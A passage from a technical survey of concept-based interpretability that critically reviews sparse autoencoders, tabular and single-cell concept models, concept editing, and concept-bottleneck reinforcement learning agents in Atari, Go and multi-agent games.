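Single units in a hidden layer are often poor candidates, because one unit may respond to several unrelated properties. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a possible cause called superposition: a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns the activations h of one layer into a longer list z with few active entries, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ. Training minimises

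‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second favours lists with few active entries. Neither term needs concept labels. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Sparse training does not guarantee this, so someone has to check it for each feature.

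### XNNTab: from hidden layer to named features

Elhadri and colleagues published XNNTab in 2025 and revised it in March 2026. It builds the predictor in four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on the task. For Adult Income, this network has three hidden layers with 100, 64 and 32 units.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer. The encoder computes z = ReLU(Mh + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder computes ĥ = Mᵀz. For Adult Income, z has 64 entries, twice as many as h.
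3. Freeze both parts and retrain only the final weights W, so that they predict the class from ĥ instead of h.
4. Multiply the two linear parts. Since Wĥ = WMᵀz, the matrix W′ = WMᵀ gives each feature its own weight for each class.

Suppose the hidden layer has two units with values (3, 4), and the only active feature has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 5. The decoder rebuilds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). With final weights (2, −1), the score is 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. The feature's combined weight is 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4, and 5 × 0.4 gives the same score of 2.

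The hidden layers and the encoder together form g, and W′ is a linear f, so the finished model is a bottleneck. The features have no names yet, so Elhadri and colleagues name them automatically.

1. Record how strongly each row activates each feature.
2. For each feature, mark the rows with the strongest activations, trying five cut-offs from 90% to 50%.
3. Use Skope-rules, a program that searches for short conditions on columns, to separate the marked rows from the rest. Every row that fits an accepted rule must be a marked row (a precision of 1), and the rule must cover at least a fifth of the marked rows (a recall of 0.2). Keep the rule with the highest recall.
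4. Use the cut-off that gives the most features a rule, and break ties by average recall.

On Adult Income, feature 40 responds strongly to 15,294 training rows. It is named by the rule "not married, education level below 13, and capital gain of at most 8,028" (level 13 is a bachelor's degree). The rule covers 11,625 of those rows, a recall of 76%. The other 3,669 activate the feature just as strongly but don't fit the rule. Among the 15 features that Elhadri and colleagues print for this dataset, recall ranges from 24% to 82%.

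These 15 features are also repetitive. Eight describe people who are unmarried or very young, and seven describe large capital gains. Three of the rules differ only in their age limits (31.5, 34.5 or 37.5) and education limits (12 or 13). This repetition is unsurprising, because the last hidden layer of a network trained to separate low from high earners mostly contains information about that distinction.

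A single rule has at most three conditions, but a prediction on Adult Income involves about 29 active features on average. The average is 115 on Covertype, a dataset about forest types, and only about three on Spambase, which contains word and character counts from emails. One Spambase rule requires frequent exclamation marks, frequent dollar signs and a run of more than 42 capital letters, a pattern most people would recognise as spam.

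Some features have no rule, yet f still uses them. f also uses each feature's exact activation, while a rule's output is only yes or no. Only the final weighted sum is fully interpretable, although Elhadri and colleagues describe the model that way. They acknowledge that the rules are added post hoc and are sometimes incomplete.

The paper describes the naming procedure's cut-off both as a threshold on the activation and as a share of the strongest activations, so anyone who reuses the procedure will need to check the code. The features it prints for the Adult dataset also match those in the 2025 workshop version, which used a fixed threshold of 0.75, a value the revised procedure does not try.

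### How accurate XNNTab is

Elhadri and colleagues compared the model with others on seven datasets, using five-fold cross-validation. The table shows F1, again with equal weight for each class. XGBoost is an ensemble of trees, and the plain network is the same kind of network without the autoencoder.

| Dataset (rows) | Logistic regression | Single tree | Plain network | XGBoost | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
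| Adult Income (48,842) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.795 |
| Churn (10,000) | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.752 |
| Credit (1,000) | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.716 | 0.700 |
| Spambase (4,601) | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.957 | 0.948 |
| Covertype (581,012) | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.878 |
| Gesture (9,873) | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.634 |
| Car (1,728) | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.974 | 0.955 |

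Adding the autoencoder to the plain network barely reduced its accuracy. XNNTab beat the single tree on every dataset and tied with logistic regression on Credit. XGBoost beat XNNTab on six datasets, most clearly on Covertype.

The comparison with interpretable models is less informative than it looks. The trees could be up to 20 levels deep, which is too deep to read. Elhadri and colleagues did not include an additive model, and for logistic regression they tuned only the number of iterations. The workshop version, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025), also reports accuracy, which on Adult Income was 85.1% for the tree and 85.0% for XNNTab. XNNTab's added complexity brings little benefit on that dataset. It is easier to justify on Gesture, where the tree's F1 was only 0.448.

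Compared with recent deep networks for tables, XNNTab had the highest accuracy on Gesture (66.5%; the next best had 65.5%) but was less accurate than InterpreTabNet on Adult Income (85.0% against 87.4%). The competitors' figures come from other papers that used different data splits, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

### Concepts in single-cell models

Rules on a few columns work poorly when a row contains thousands of correlated genes. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) used another method to name features in two networks pretrained on large collections of cells. scVI summarises 8,000 genes in 50 numbers per cell, and scGPT summarises 1,200 genes in 512 numbers. The paper's sparse autoencoders kept only the largest entries of z, 8 of 500 for scVI and 80 of 5,000 for scGPT.

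To find the genes behind a concept, they took the ten cells that activate it most. For each, they found the three most similar cells that do not activate the concept, and copied one gene's value at a time from a similar cell into the original. If copying a gene's value lowers the activation from 2.0 to 1.4, that gene scores 0.6. Replacing the highest-scoring genes all at once weakened the concepts more than replacing the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups of cells.

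An immunologist then examined 20 concepts and 20 single units from each network, without knowing which were which. The concepts were easier to interpret than the units in both networks. For nearly half of the concepts, though, neither the immunologist nor a program that compares genes with known biological processes found an interpretation. Claye and colleagues suggest that biologists may not yet know enough to recognise some of these. Others may have no meaning, and one expert's judgement of 20 concepts out of thousands is too little evidence to identify them.

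The expert and the program sometimes gave the same concept different names. They agreed on one scGPT concept, which both named as the presentation of foreign molecules to the immune system. For one scVI concept, the expert wrote "activated antigen-presenting cells", while the program returned a signalling process called NF-kappaB. The first name describes a kind of cell and the second a process, so both could be partly right. The program's database also has large gaps, since 5,113 of scVI's 8,000 genes belong to no process in it.

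Claye and colleagues trained autoencoders on two separate collections of immune cells to see whether the same concepts would appear in both. Some concepts did, more often in scVI than in scGPT. The two concepts in one matched pair shared none of their ten most important genes, but the genes belonged to the same family. Someone who compares only gene names would miss such a match.

A linear classifier predicted cell type with 86% accuracy from the concepts and 87% from the original units, so the concepts kept most of the relevant information. For the phase of the cell cycle, which had three possible answers, accuracy was only about 49% from either the concepts or the units. These figures measure completeness and don't test whether the concepts are named correctly.

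### When biologists supply the concepts

Concept names are less of a problem if biologists choose the concepts before training. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presented scCBGM, which predicts how a given cell would look with different concept values, for example after a drug treatment. Its concepts can be cell types, treatments, doses or activity scores for known pathways. The model edits a cell in three steps.

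1. Encode the cell into predicted concepts ĉ and a list u of unlabelled numbers that describe everything else.
2. Change the chosen concepts and leave u as it is.
3. Decode both into a new gene-expression profile.

The list u is a side channel. The loss includes the sum of squared covariances between every concept and every entry of u, to discourage hidden copies of the concepts in u. But covariance measures only linear relationships. For example, an entry of u could be 2 in all untreated cells, 0 in half of the treated cells and 4 in the other half. Its average is 2 in both groups, so its covariance with treatment is zero, even though the entry identifies every treated cell.

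Biological labels are often wrong or missing. The concept loss skips missing labels, and the decoder receives ĉ at every layer so that it relies more on the concepts. On synthetic cells, scCBGM predicted the effects of edits better than a standard generative bottleneck, both with clean labels and with wrong, irrelevant, missing or duplicated concepts.

In a test on real cells, Andersson and colleagues held out treated cells of particular subtypes and tried to predict them from untreated ones. They divided the distance between the predicted and real treated cells by the distance from the real cells to the closest population in the training data. A ratio below 1 means the predicted cells are closer to the real ones than any training population is. On immune cells treated with interferon-β, scCBGM had ratios below 1 for four of seven cell groups, ranging from 0.11 to 0.38, while the standard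 bottleneck had a ratio below 1 for one. Adding a second generative model that uses ĉ and u to scCBGM raised the count to five. Neither version got below 1 for the two groups of monocytes.

The ratio compares populations of cells because nobody can measure the same cell with and without treatment, so a good score doesn't show that the edit is right for an individual cell. scCBGM can combine known concepts in new ways, but it cannot edit a concept that was absent from training. A sparse autoencoder could suggest such a concept, but biologists would then have to define and label it.

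### Inside a tabular foundation model

Biologists can also use known concepts to inspect a network without changing it. In *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) inspected TabPFN in a similar way. TabPFN is a pretrained network that can make predictions on new tables without tuning. They gave it emergency-department records with 64 columns, such as vital signs and earlier illnesses, and four tasks, such as predicting death in hospital. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, from "diseases of the circulatory system" down to single conditions.

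They scored each unit-concept pair in two ways. Saliency measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Selectivity is the unit's saliency for that concept divided by its total saliency for all concepts. A unit with saliency 0.2 for heart failure and 0.1 for each of two other concepts has a selectivity of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for heart failure. With six more concepts at 0.1 each, the selectivity drops to 0.2, although the unit hasn't changed. Selectivity scores are therefore comparable only when computed over the same list of concepts.

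TabPFN reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.85. Knauer and colleagues shuffled the concept labels across patients to see which scores could arise by chance, and found that fewer than 1% of the units were significantly salient and selective for a concept. One unit in the first layer responded more to one group of fluid and electrolyte disorders than to fluid loss, although a single input column combines the two. A unit near the end of the network responded to circulatory disease in general.

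TabPFN may still represent the other concepts despite the small share, since superposition would spread them over many units. Knauer and colleagues did not change any activations, so the scores do not show that TabPFN uses the concepts it does represent.

### Correcting concepts in a trained network

In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues had already developed a three-step method for changing concepts inside a trained network. It needs a small validation set with concept labels.

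1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activations z of one layer.
2. To set the concepts to new values c′, search for activations z′ that minimise λL_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′). The first term makes the probe read the desired concepts, and the second keeps z′ close to the original activations.
3. Pass z′ through the remaining layers to get the new prediction.

Suppose a loan network has two activations, z = (1, 1), and a probe detects "heavy debt burden" when 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ − 2 is above zero. The score is −0.6. Moving z by one unit along the probe's direction gives (1.6, 1.8) and raises the score to 0.4, so the probe now detects the concept. If the remaining layer computes the risk as 2z₁ − z₂, the risk rises from 1 to 1.4. If it computes the risk as 4z₁ − 3z₂, the risk stays at 1, so this edit has no effect on the prediction even though the concept is just as easy to detect.

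Laguna and colleagues therefore also fine-tune the network to respond to such edits. They set a random half of the concepts to their true values, compute z′, and train the layers after the edit to predict the correct target from z′. The earlier layers stay fixed, so the probe remains valid.

The test used synthetic tables with 50,000 rows, 1,500 columns and 30 yes-or-no concepts. When the concepts fully determined the target, corrections improved the untuned network, but less than they improved a concept bottleneck. After fine-tuning, corrections helped about as much as in the bottleneck. Without corrections, the network's AUC was 0.686 before fine-tuning and 0.695 after, compared with 0.713 for the bottleneck.

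Corrections still had a clear effect with only 50 labelled rows, 0.5% of the 10,000-row validation set. A bottleneck trained on the same number of rows did worse. In a second setting, where the target also depended on 90 unlabelled concepts, both the untuned and the fine-tuned network predicted better than the bottleneck, which could use only the 30 labelled concepts.

Laguna and colleagues warn that if the probe predicts the concepts poorly, edits are likely to be spurious and may harm predictions. Large edits may also produce activations that no real row would produce. Many edited vectors already lay outside the usual range at λ = 0.4, and the main experiments used λ = 0.8. Corrections succeeded on synthetic tables, but on chest x-rays they helped only after the network was fine-tuned.

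### Choosing between the two routes

The choice between training a bottleneck from the start and fine-tuning an existing network depends mostly on the number of labelled rows and the completeness of the concepts. The bottleneck is the better choice if thousands of rows have labels and the concepts cover what the task depends on. In the synthetic tables with complete concepts, it predicted the concepts with an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.716 for a probe on the trained network. Fine-tuning is more promising when only a few dozen rows have labels or important concepts are missing.

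Without any labels, the builder can use XNNTab's approach or TabCBM, which learns its concepts during training. Someone has to name the concepts that either method finds, so the builder should first ask who will do this and how many features they can examine. Probes and sparse autoencoders can describe a network that nobody is allowed to change, but a person correcting its predictions will need edits like those of Laguna and colleagues.

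### How a wrong name would show

Rows that do not fit a feature's name are the first sign that the name is wrong. For feature 40, a builder should read some of the 3,669 rows that activate the feature but break the rule. If most are married people with little education, the feature may mean "likely to earn little", and "not married" describes only its most common case. The builder should also test the rule on new rows, because its precision of 1 was measured on the data used to derive it. New rows that fit the rule without activating the feature would show that the rule is too broad.

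Changing the columns is a stronger test. If the builder takes an unmarried person's row, changes marital status to "married" and adjusts the related columns, the activation of feature 40 should fall. If it stays the same, the feature probably responds to something that often accompanies being unmarried, such as youth. Claye and colleagues apply the same idea to cells by replacing genes.

An explanation can mislead even when the feature names are correct, if the named features account for too little of the prediction. Suppose the named features add 1.5 to the score for high income and the unnamed ones subtract 2.0. The model predicts low income, but the reader sees only reasons for high income. Each explanation should therefore include the unnamed features' contribution.

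## Reinforcement learning: building an agent that acts through concepts

In a concept policy, π(s) = f(g(s)), an agent chooses each action from concepts alone, such as "obstacle ahead". Nobody tells the agent the correct action, so f learns from rewards. Ye and colleagues write the loss for the whole policy as

L = L_RL + λ L_C,

where L_RL is the loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm and L_C is the same kind of concept loss as in an image model. A common choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In simplified form, its loss is the average of −A · log π(a | s), where the advantage A measures how much better action a turned out than the agent expected in state s.

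Suppose a driving agent brakes with probability 0.5, and braking turns out well, with an advantage of 2. The first term is −2 × ln 0.5 = 1.39. There was an obstacle, and g assigned "obstacle ahead" a probability of 0.8, so the concept loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. With λ = 10, the total is 1.39 + 2.23 = 3.62. Training lowers this total by making braking more likely and raising the 0.8 towards 1.

This is joint training. If a program can supply the true concepts in every state, f can also learn by acting on them, while g learns separately. Ye and colleagues trained agents this way to estimate the highest reward a concept policy could reach.

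### Concept Policy Models

Ye and colleagues trace concept bottlenecks in policies to two earlier papers. The one they use as their reference, *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), introduces a design called Concept Policy Models and tests it on a game of tag between two teams of robots. The attackers try to reach a goal before the defenders tag them. Only the defenders learn, and their input lists every robot's position, velocity and orientation, and whether it has been tagged.

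An expert chose five kinds of concept: whether an opponent is within tagging range, the attackers' strategy (left, right or random), which opponent to pursue, the angle to each opponent, and the distance to each opponent. Training repeats a four-step cycle for a total of 10 million time steps.

1. The defenders play with their current policy.
2. A program computes the true concepts in every state they visit.
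3. The algorithm estimates the advantage of each action.
4. Both losses update the network, with λ = 10. The concept loss is the squared error for angles and distances. For categories it is the focal loss, which gives more weight to badly predicted examples and so helps with rare concepts.

Step 2 requires a concept label for every visited state. A simulator can provide these labels, but there are too many for people to write. Ye and colleagues trained a single-agent version that used between 1 and 15 million labels per task.

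Zabounidis and colleagues compared a "hard" model, in which f receives only the concepts, with a "soft" one that adds a side channel but has no concepts for angle and distance. To limit how much the side channel duplicated the concepts, they reduced the correlations between the two, but only partially, because stronger decorrelation made training less stable. The table shows how often the defenders won.

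| Game | Standard policy | Soft | Soft, corrected | Hard | Hard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 51% | 55% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 55% | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 32% | 40% | 78% | 86% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation the hard model was clearly the best, and most of its advantage came from the angle and distance concepts. It still won 80% of the two-against-two games with only these concepts, but won 23% without them. The standard policy had to work out angles and distances from absolute positions, and it ended up driving in circles while constantly trying to tag. A fairer comparison would give it the angles and distances as inputs. The results show that predicting useful quantities helps an agent learn, but they are weaker evidence that the bottleneck itself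 helps.

The concept predictions became much worse on real robots, which move differently from simulated ones. The squared error for angles rose from 0.10 to 3.48. Correcting all concepts at every step raised the hard model's wins from 5 to 19 out of 20 games, the only statistically significant gain from corrections. Its win rate was 80% when the researchers corrected only angles and distances, and 20% when they corrected only the other concepts. Corrections did not help the soft model, probably because it has no angles or distances to correct and nobody can correct its side channel.

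No person could correct 13 values at every step of a game, so a program made the corrections using measurements from a motion-capture system. The policy receives the same measurements as input, so a builder could compute the angles and distances directly and use a learned g only for concepts without a formula, such as the attackers' strategy. Whether g needs to be learned was also a question for molecular descriptors, which RDKit can compute.

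Zabounidis and colleagues also forced concepts to fixed values to see how behaviour changed. With "within range" set to true, the defenders tried to tag far more often. With the strategy set to "left" or "right", they moved to intercept attackers on that side. When both defenders had to pursue the same opponent, they won less often. Such checks are easy to run and can reveal a policy that ignores a concept or responds to it in the wrong direction.

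### Categories, numbers and motion

A builder has to decide whether each concept is a category or a number. Ye and colleagues used numbers for concepts such as the pole's angle in a task where a cart balances a pole, and categories for grid worlds and Atari games. For a categorical concept, their f receives only the most likely category, so the probabilities of the other categories cannot leak information the way a score between 0 and 1 can. But the reward cannot improve g through the step that picks the most likely category, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves that category the same.

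Categories suit a concept like "door open" but are awkward for positions. In the Atari game Boxing, the eight concepts are the coordinates of two boxers in two frames, each with 160 or 210 possible values, which makes 1,480 categories. The usual classification loss penalises a prediction that is one pixel off as heavily as one 100 pixels off. Ye and colleagues count predictions within five pixels as correct when they measure accuracy, but a squared error would also take distance into account during training.

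Some concepts can't be determined from a single frame. A still image of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction. Computing velocity takes two frames, acceleration three, and jerk, the change in acceleration, four. If a paddle's position in four frames is 10, 12, 16 and 23, its velocities are 2, 4 and 7, its accelerations 2 and 3, and its jerk 1. Ye and colleagues include all three quantities among their seven concepts for Pong.

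The simplest solution is to give g several recent frames. Another is to use the positions in successive frames as separate concepts, as in Boxing, and have f compute the motion. Zabounidis and colleagues put a recurrent layer before the concepts to carry forward a summary of earlier states. A concept can then depend on anything that happened earlier in the game, which makes it harder to tell why g predicted it. With any of these designs, an annotator who labels velocity needs to see as many frames as the concept requires.

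### What the value network may see

PPO trains a value network alongside the policy to estimate V(s), the expected future reward from state s. The advantage is the difference between the reward the agent actually collects and this estimate. If the estimate was 0.5 and the agent collected 0.8, the advantage is 0.3, and the action becomes more likely. After training, the agent can act without the value network.

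In Concept Policy Models, the value network and the policy both take the concepts and the side channel as input. If the concepts omit something that affects future rewards, the value estimates will be poor. With joint training, the value loss also pushes g to encode the missing information in the concept values, which is another way leakage can occur.

Ye and colleagues instead let the value network read the image features that g extracts before predicting concepts. The policy still has to act through the concepts. In preliminary experiments, this worked better, while giving the raw image to both networks separately made the policy harder to learn.

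The drawback is that only the policy is interpretable. A user can see which concepts led the agent to brake, but not why the value network gave the state a low value. This matters little if the finished agent will act without the value network, but it matters more to a developer who wants to know why training reinforced a strange action.

Algorithms based on action values don't allow this choice. They estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action and pick the action with the highest value, so the values must be computed from the concepts, as Q(s, a) = f(g(s)), with one output of f per action.

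### Objects, relations and a decision tree

Many concepts in games relate two objects, such as the distance from a paddle to a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) build these concepts from simpler ones in a second layer. They construct the resulting agents, which they call successive concept bottleneck agents, in four steps.

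1. An object extractor lists the objects in recent frames with their type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
2. Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as the distance between two objects, and into quantities such as speed.
3. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from the results.
4. A decision tree learns to imitate this network and replaces it.

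The first two steps make up g, and the tree is f. A reader can follow a decision through the tree from top to bottom. In Skiing, for instance, the agent steers right when its horizontal distance from the left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

The tree needs the explicit relations. Without them, its scores fell on six of nine Atari games, while the neural network's fell noticeably on only one. A network can subtract one position from another, but a tree can only approximate the difference, just as it can only approximate the debt burden in the loan example.

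Nobody had to label the objects, because a program called OCAtari reads them from the game's memory. The main experiments therefore test the formulas and the tree with a nearly perfect object extractor. To check the effect of extraction errors, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects with a probability of 5% and added random errors of about three pixels to their positions. The neural version of the agent still learned about as well on every game except Kangaroo. A follow-up, *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), replaced OCAtari with object extractors trained without labels.

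The next table gives average scores on five of the games. For the "guided" agents, a person removed concepts and sometimes added rewards. The deep network learned from images.

| Game | Deep network | Unguided concept agent | Guided concept agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
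| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their agents perform at least as well as deep ones. But the comparison favors the concept agents, because the same kind of deep network scored 13,297 on Kangaroo instead of 790 with an older version of the games and the usual limits on the size of rewards. Guidance can also hurt performance, as on Boxing, where the guided agent did worse than both of the others.

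### What the tree revealed about Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The unguided agent scored well, but its tree chose actions from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay. When a random agent played, the correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle is the more reliable cue.

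They then made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The concept agent dropped to the level of random play, and so did deep networks trained on the normal game. Importance maps for the deep networks had suggested a sensible strategy because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, but such maps show only which regions matter, not how the network uses them.

Hiding a paddle creates images that a deep network has never seen, so its failure alone doesn't prove that it relied on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball, and they drew the same conclusion. The evidence that the concept agent relies on the opponent is stronger, because anyone can read the comparison in its tree.

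The remedy was to remove the opponent from the list of objects, an example of choosing concepts by hand. The resulting agent could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. The problem had been an extra concept that happened to predict the right action in training. Measuring completeness would not have revealed it, because the original concepts were more than sufficient for a high score.

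Named concepts can also improve the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is meant to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents stay there. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the child, and the agent then completed the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags, and it learned to stop between them. It skied on only after they added a reward for speed. Some of the printed reward formulas seem to favour larger distances, contrary to the text, so the signs are worth checking before reuse.

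### Concepts from clusters of game positions

Both designs so far need someone to define the concepts. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) instead finds them by clustering, as GCExplainer does for the nodes of a graph, and then forces the agent to act through the clusters. The agents play Go on a 7×7 board.

1. Train an ordinary agent and freeze the part of its network that turns a board into 128 numbers.
2. Record these numbers during play and group them into 64 clusters with k-means.
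3. Train a new policy that receives only the number of the cluster to which the current board belongs.

The bottleneck did not reduce the win rate of the strongest agent, which was trained with PPO. With the bottleneck, this agent won 99.1% of games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% without clusters.

To test whether the clusters affect play, Pravetz took 500 boards and replaced each board's cluster with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 replacements. He presents this as evidence that the concepts cause the agent's decisions, but the new policy has no other input apart from the rule that moves must be legal, so any change in the move has to come from the cluster. The policy is in effect a table with 64 rows, one for each cluster, and each row ranks the possible moves. The 69.4% measures how often two rows lead to different moves on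 the same board.

The ablations are more informative. Pravetz tested one cluster at a time, replacing the agent's move with a random legal one whenever the board fell into that cluster, and played 500 games for each cluster.

| Cluster | Share of states | Win rate after ablation (100% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| 47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| 29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

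Cluster 47 is active more than twice as often as cluster 16, but playing random moves in cluster 47 lowers the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points, compared with 48.2 for cluster 16. How often a concept is active is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Random moves may do less harm in cluster 47 because it contains many boards on which almost any move will do. Pravetz also reports that three ablations raised the win rate, which is impossible if it started at 100%, so small differences are not very reliable.

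A high win rate is also weak evidence that the 64 clusters capture 64 strategic situations. Another agent, which had learned by imitating GnuGo, put every board it met during play into a single cluster, so its policy followed one fixed ranking of moves. It still won 98% of its games. On such a small board, GnuGo evidently loses to an opponent whose moves hardly depend on the position.

The same doubt applies to Pravetz's main application, transferring a policy from one agent to another. He matched the two agents' clusters by the similarity of their centres and let the second agent use the first one's table. Two of six pairs beat GnuGo reliably, with win rates of 69.5% and 76.4%. Without the matching step, the first of these pairs had a win rate of 9.2%. But random matchings gave win rates from 0% to 96%, and the similarity of the matched centres did not predict success. The transfer may have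 worked simply because the table contains moves that are good on many boards, without the two agents sharing any concepts.

When Pravetz repeated the clustering with three random starting points, the groups changed considerably. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.214. The index ignores how clusters are numbered, so arbitrary numbering does not explain the low value, although Pravetz partly attributes it to that. The boards in cluster 16 may not be grouped together in another run.

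The method failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the PPO agent's score fell from 15.1 to 0.3 points per life, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that k-means grouped frames that look alike but require opposite moves, because the clusters contained no information about the ball's velocity. This is the multi-frame problem again, and because the method has no named concepts, a builder cannot fix it by adding "ball velocity" to a list of concepts.

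### Latent concepts for teams

Teams of agents pose another difficulty because each agent sees only part of the situation. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for StarCraft battles and a foraging game without concept labels. Each agent chooses its action as follows.

1. Summarise its own observations and past actions in one vector, and turn this into a fixed number of concepts. Each concept has a probability p of being present.
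2. Represent each concept by a vector, p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻, which mixes a "present" version c⁺ and an "absent" version c⁻.
3. Compress the concepts of all agents into a shared summary z. During training, a decoder must rebuild the full state of the game from z.
4. Use z to weight each concept by its own relevance and by how it combines with teammates' concepts. A linear function of the weighted sum gives the value of each action.

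Another decoder rebuilds each agent's own observation from its concepts, so that the concepts reflect what the agent can see. A third network predicts the next concepts, and its errors give agents an extra reward for exploring unfamiliar situations.

The method won more often than earlier ones on the hardest StarCraft maps, winning over 90% of games on one of them. The concepts account for only part of this result, because without the exploration reward, the agents got stuck in poor strategies on that map. As described, the method needs every agent's concepts to compute z during play, so the agents have to share information that a purely local method wouldn't have.

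Sun and colleagues name the concepts afterwards. They measure how strongly a small change in each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as an enemy's state, and then assign each part to a different concept. In one battle, "Concept 9" was assigned to a single enemy unit. The concept's activation rose sharply just as the team began a coordinated counter-attack, which is consistent with the agents having agreed on a target.

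The name is still tentative. The assignment gives every part of the observation its own concept, even if several concepts influence it about equally, so the tidy list of names comes partly from the procedure. The measurement also covers the decoder, not the choice of action. Changing Concept 9 during a battle and watching whom the agents attack would test the name more directly. Also, f receives a vector that can carry much more information than p, the single number a reader sees.

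*Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an earlier method that interprets its unlabelled concepts through features such as an agent's health and its distance from enemies. In one battle, an agent's contribution to a randomly chosen concept was high early on, probably while the agent was under attack, and strongly negative once its health had reached zero. This shows that the concept varies with health, but "low health", "under attack" and "out of the fight" would all fit as labels.

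### A causal effect without a name

Cluster 16 clearly affects how the Go agent plays, but Pravetz does not describe what the boards in the cluster have in common. If a concept is a property that the model uses and that a person can name or recognise, the cluster so far meets only the first condition.

A looser standard is arguably justified. A probe can find a named concept that has no effect on the output, whereas the effect of cluster 16 is measured. Experts also recognise situations they cannot put into words, so a strong Go player might sort boards into this cluster correctly without having a term for it, which would be enough to call it a concept.

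Until someone tries, however, the cluster cannot serve most of a bottleneck's purposes. A person corrects a concept by comparing its value with the truth, but nobody can say whether a board truly belongs to cluster 16, or whether the agent should rely on that cluster. Delfosse and colleagues recognised the mistake in Pong because they understood what "distance between the paddles" meant. If an unnamed cluster had held the same information, an ablation would have shown that the cluster mattered, and a builder might have taken this as a sign of good play.

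It is safer to treat such a cluster as a candidate concept. A builder can repeat the clustering from several starting points and keep the clusters that reappear. One Go player could then look at boards near the centre and edge of each cluster and write a description, which a second player could use to sort new boards. If the second player's sorting agrees with the clusters, the description is good enough to serve as a name.

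## Reinforcement learning: choosing which concepts the agent needs

A concept policy may have far more candidate concepts than a person could check. In one set of experiments, Pong alone had 228, because the researchers split every position, speed and distance at several thresholds, as in "ball velocity below −1". A shorter list is easier to read and correct, but the concepts' names don't show which ones the agent can do without. Delfosse and colleagues relied on experts to remove concepts, and *CDE* (2025) objects that predefined concepts may have to change with each environment.

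A common rule for images is to discard rare concepts. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of 18 x-ray concepts because each was absent from at least 95% of the training images. This left too few positive examples to learn them, and including them made the predicted grades worse. For an agent, a rarer concept can matter more than a common one, as with the Go clusters of Pravetz. For example, "about to hit a wall" may be true in only 1% of states but determine whether the agent wins or loses.

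Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), an algorithm from April 2026, instead looks for decision-relevant concepts. A concept is decision-relevant if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that call for different actions. DRS takes a list of yes-or-no candidate concepts and a number k, and looks for the k concepts that best prevent such confusion.

### The cost of confusing two states

If two states have the same concept values, f receives the same input in both, so the agent has to treat them alike. The cost depends on how much the states differ. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Q-distance between two states is the largest difference for any action:

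D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the set fails to separate. If ε is 0, these states have identical action values, so the agent loses nothing by treating them as the same.

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on the loss when ε is larger. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy that treats merged states alike loses, in any state, at most

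2ε / (1 − γ)².

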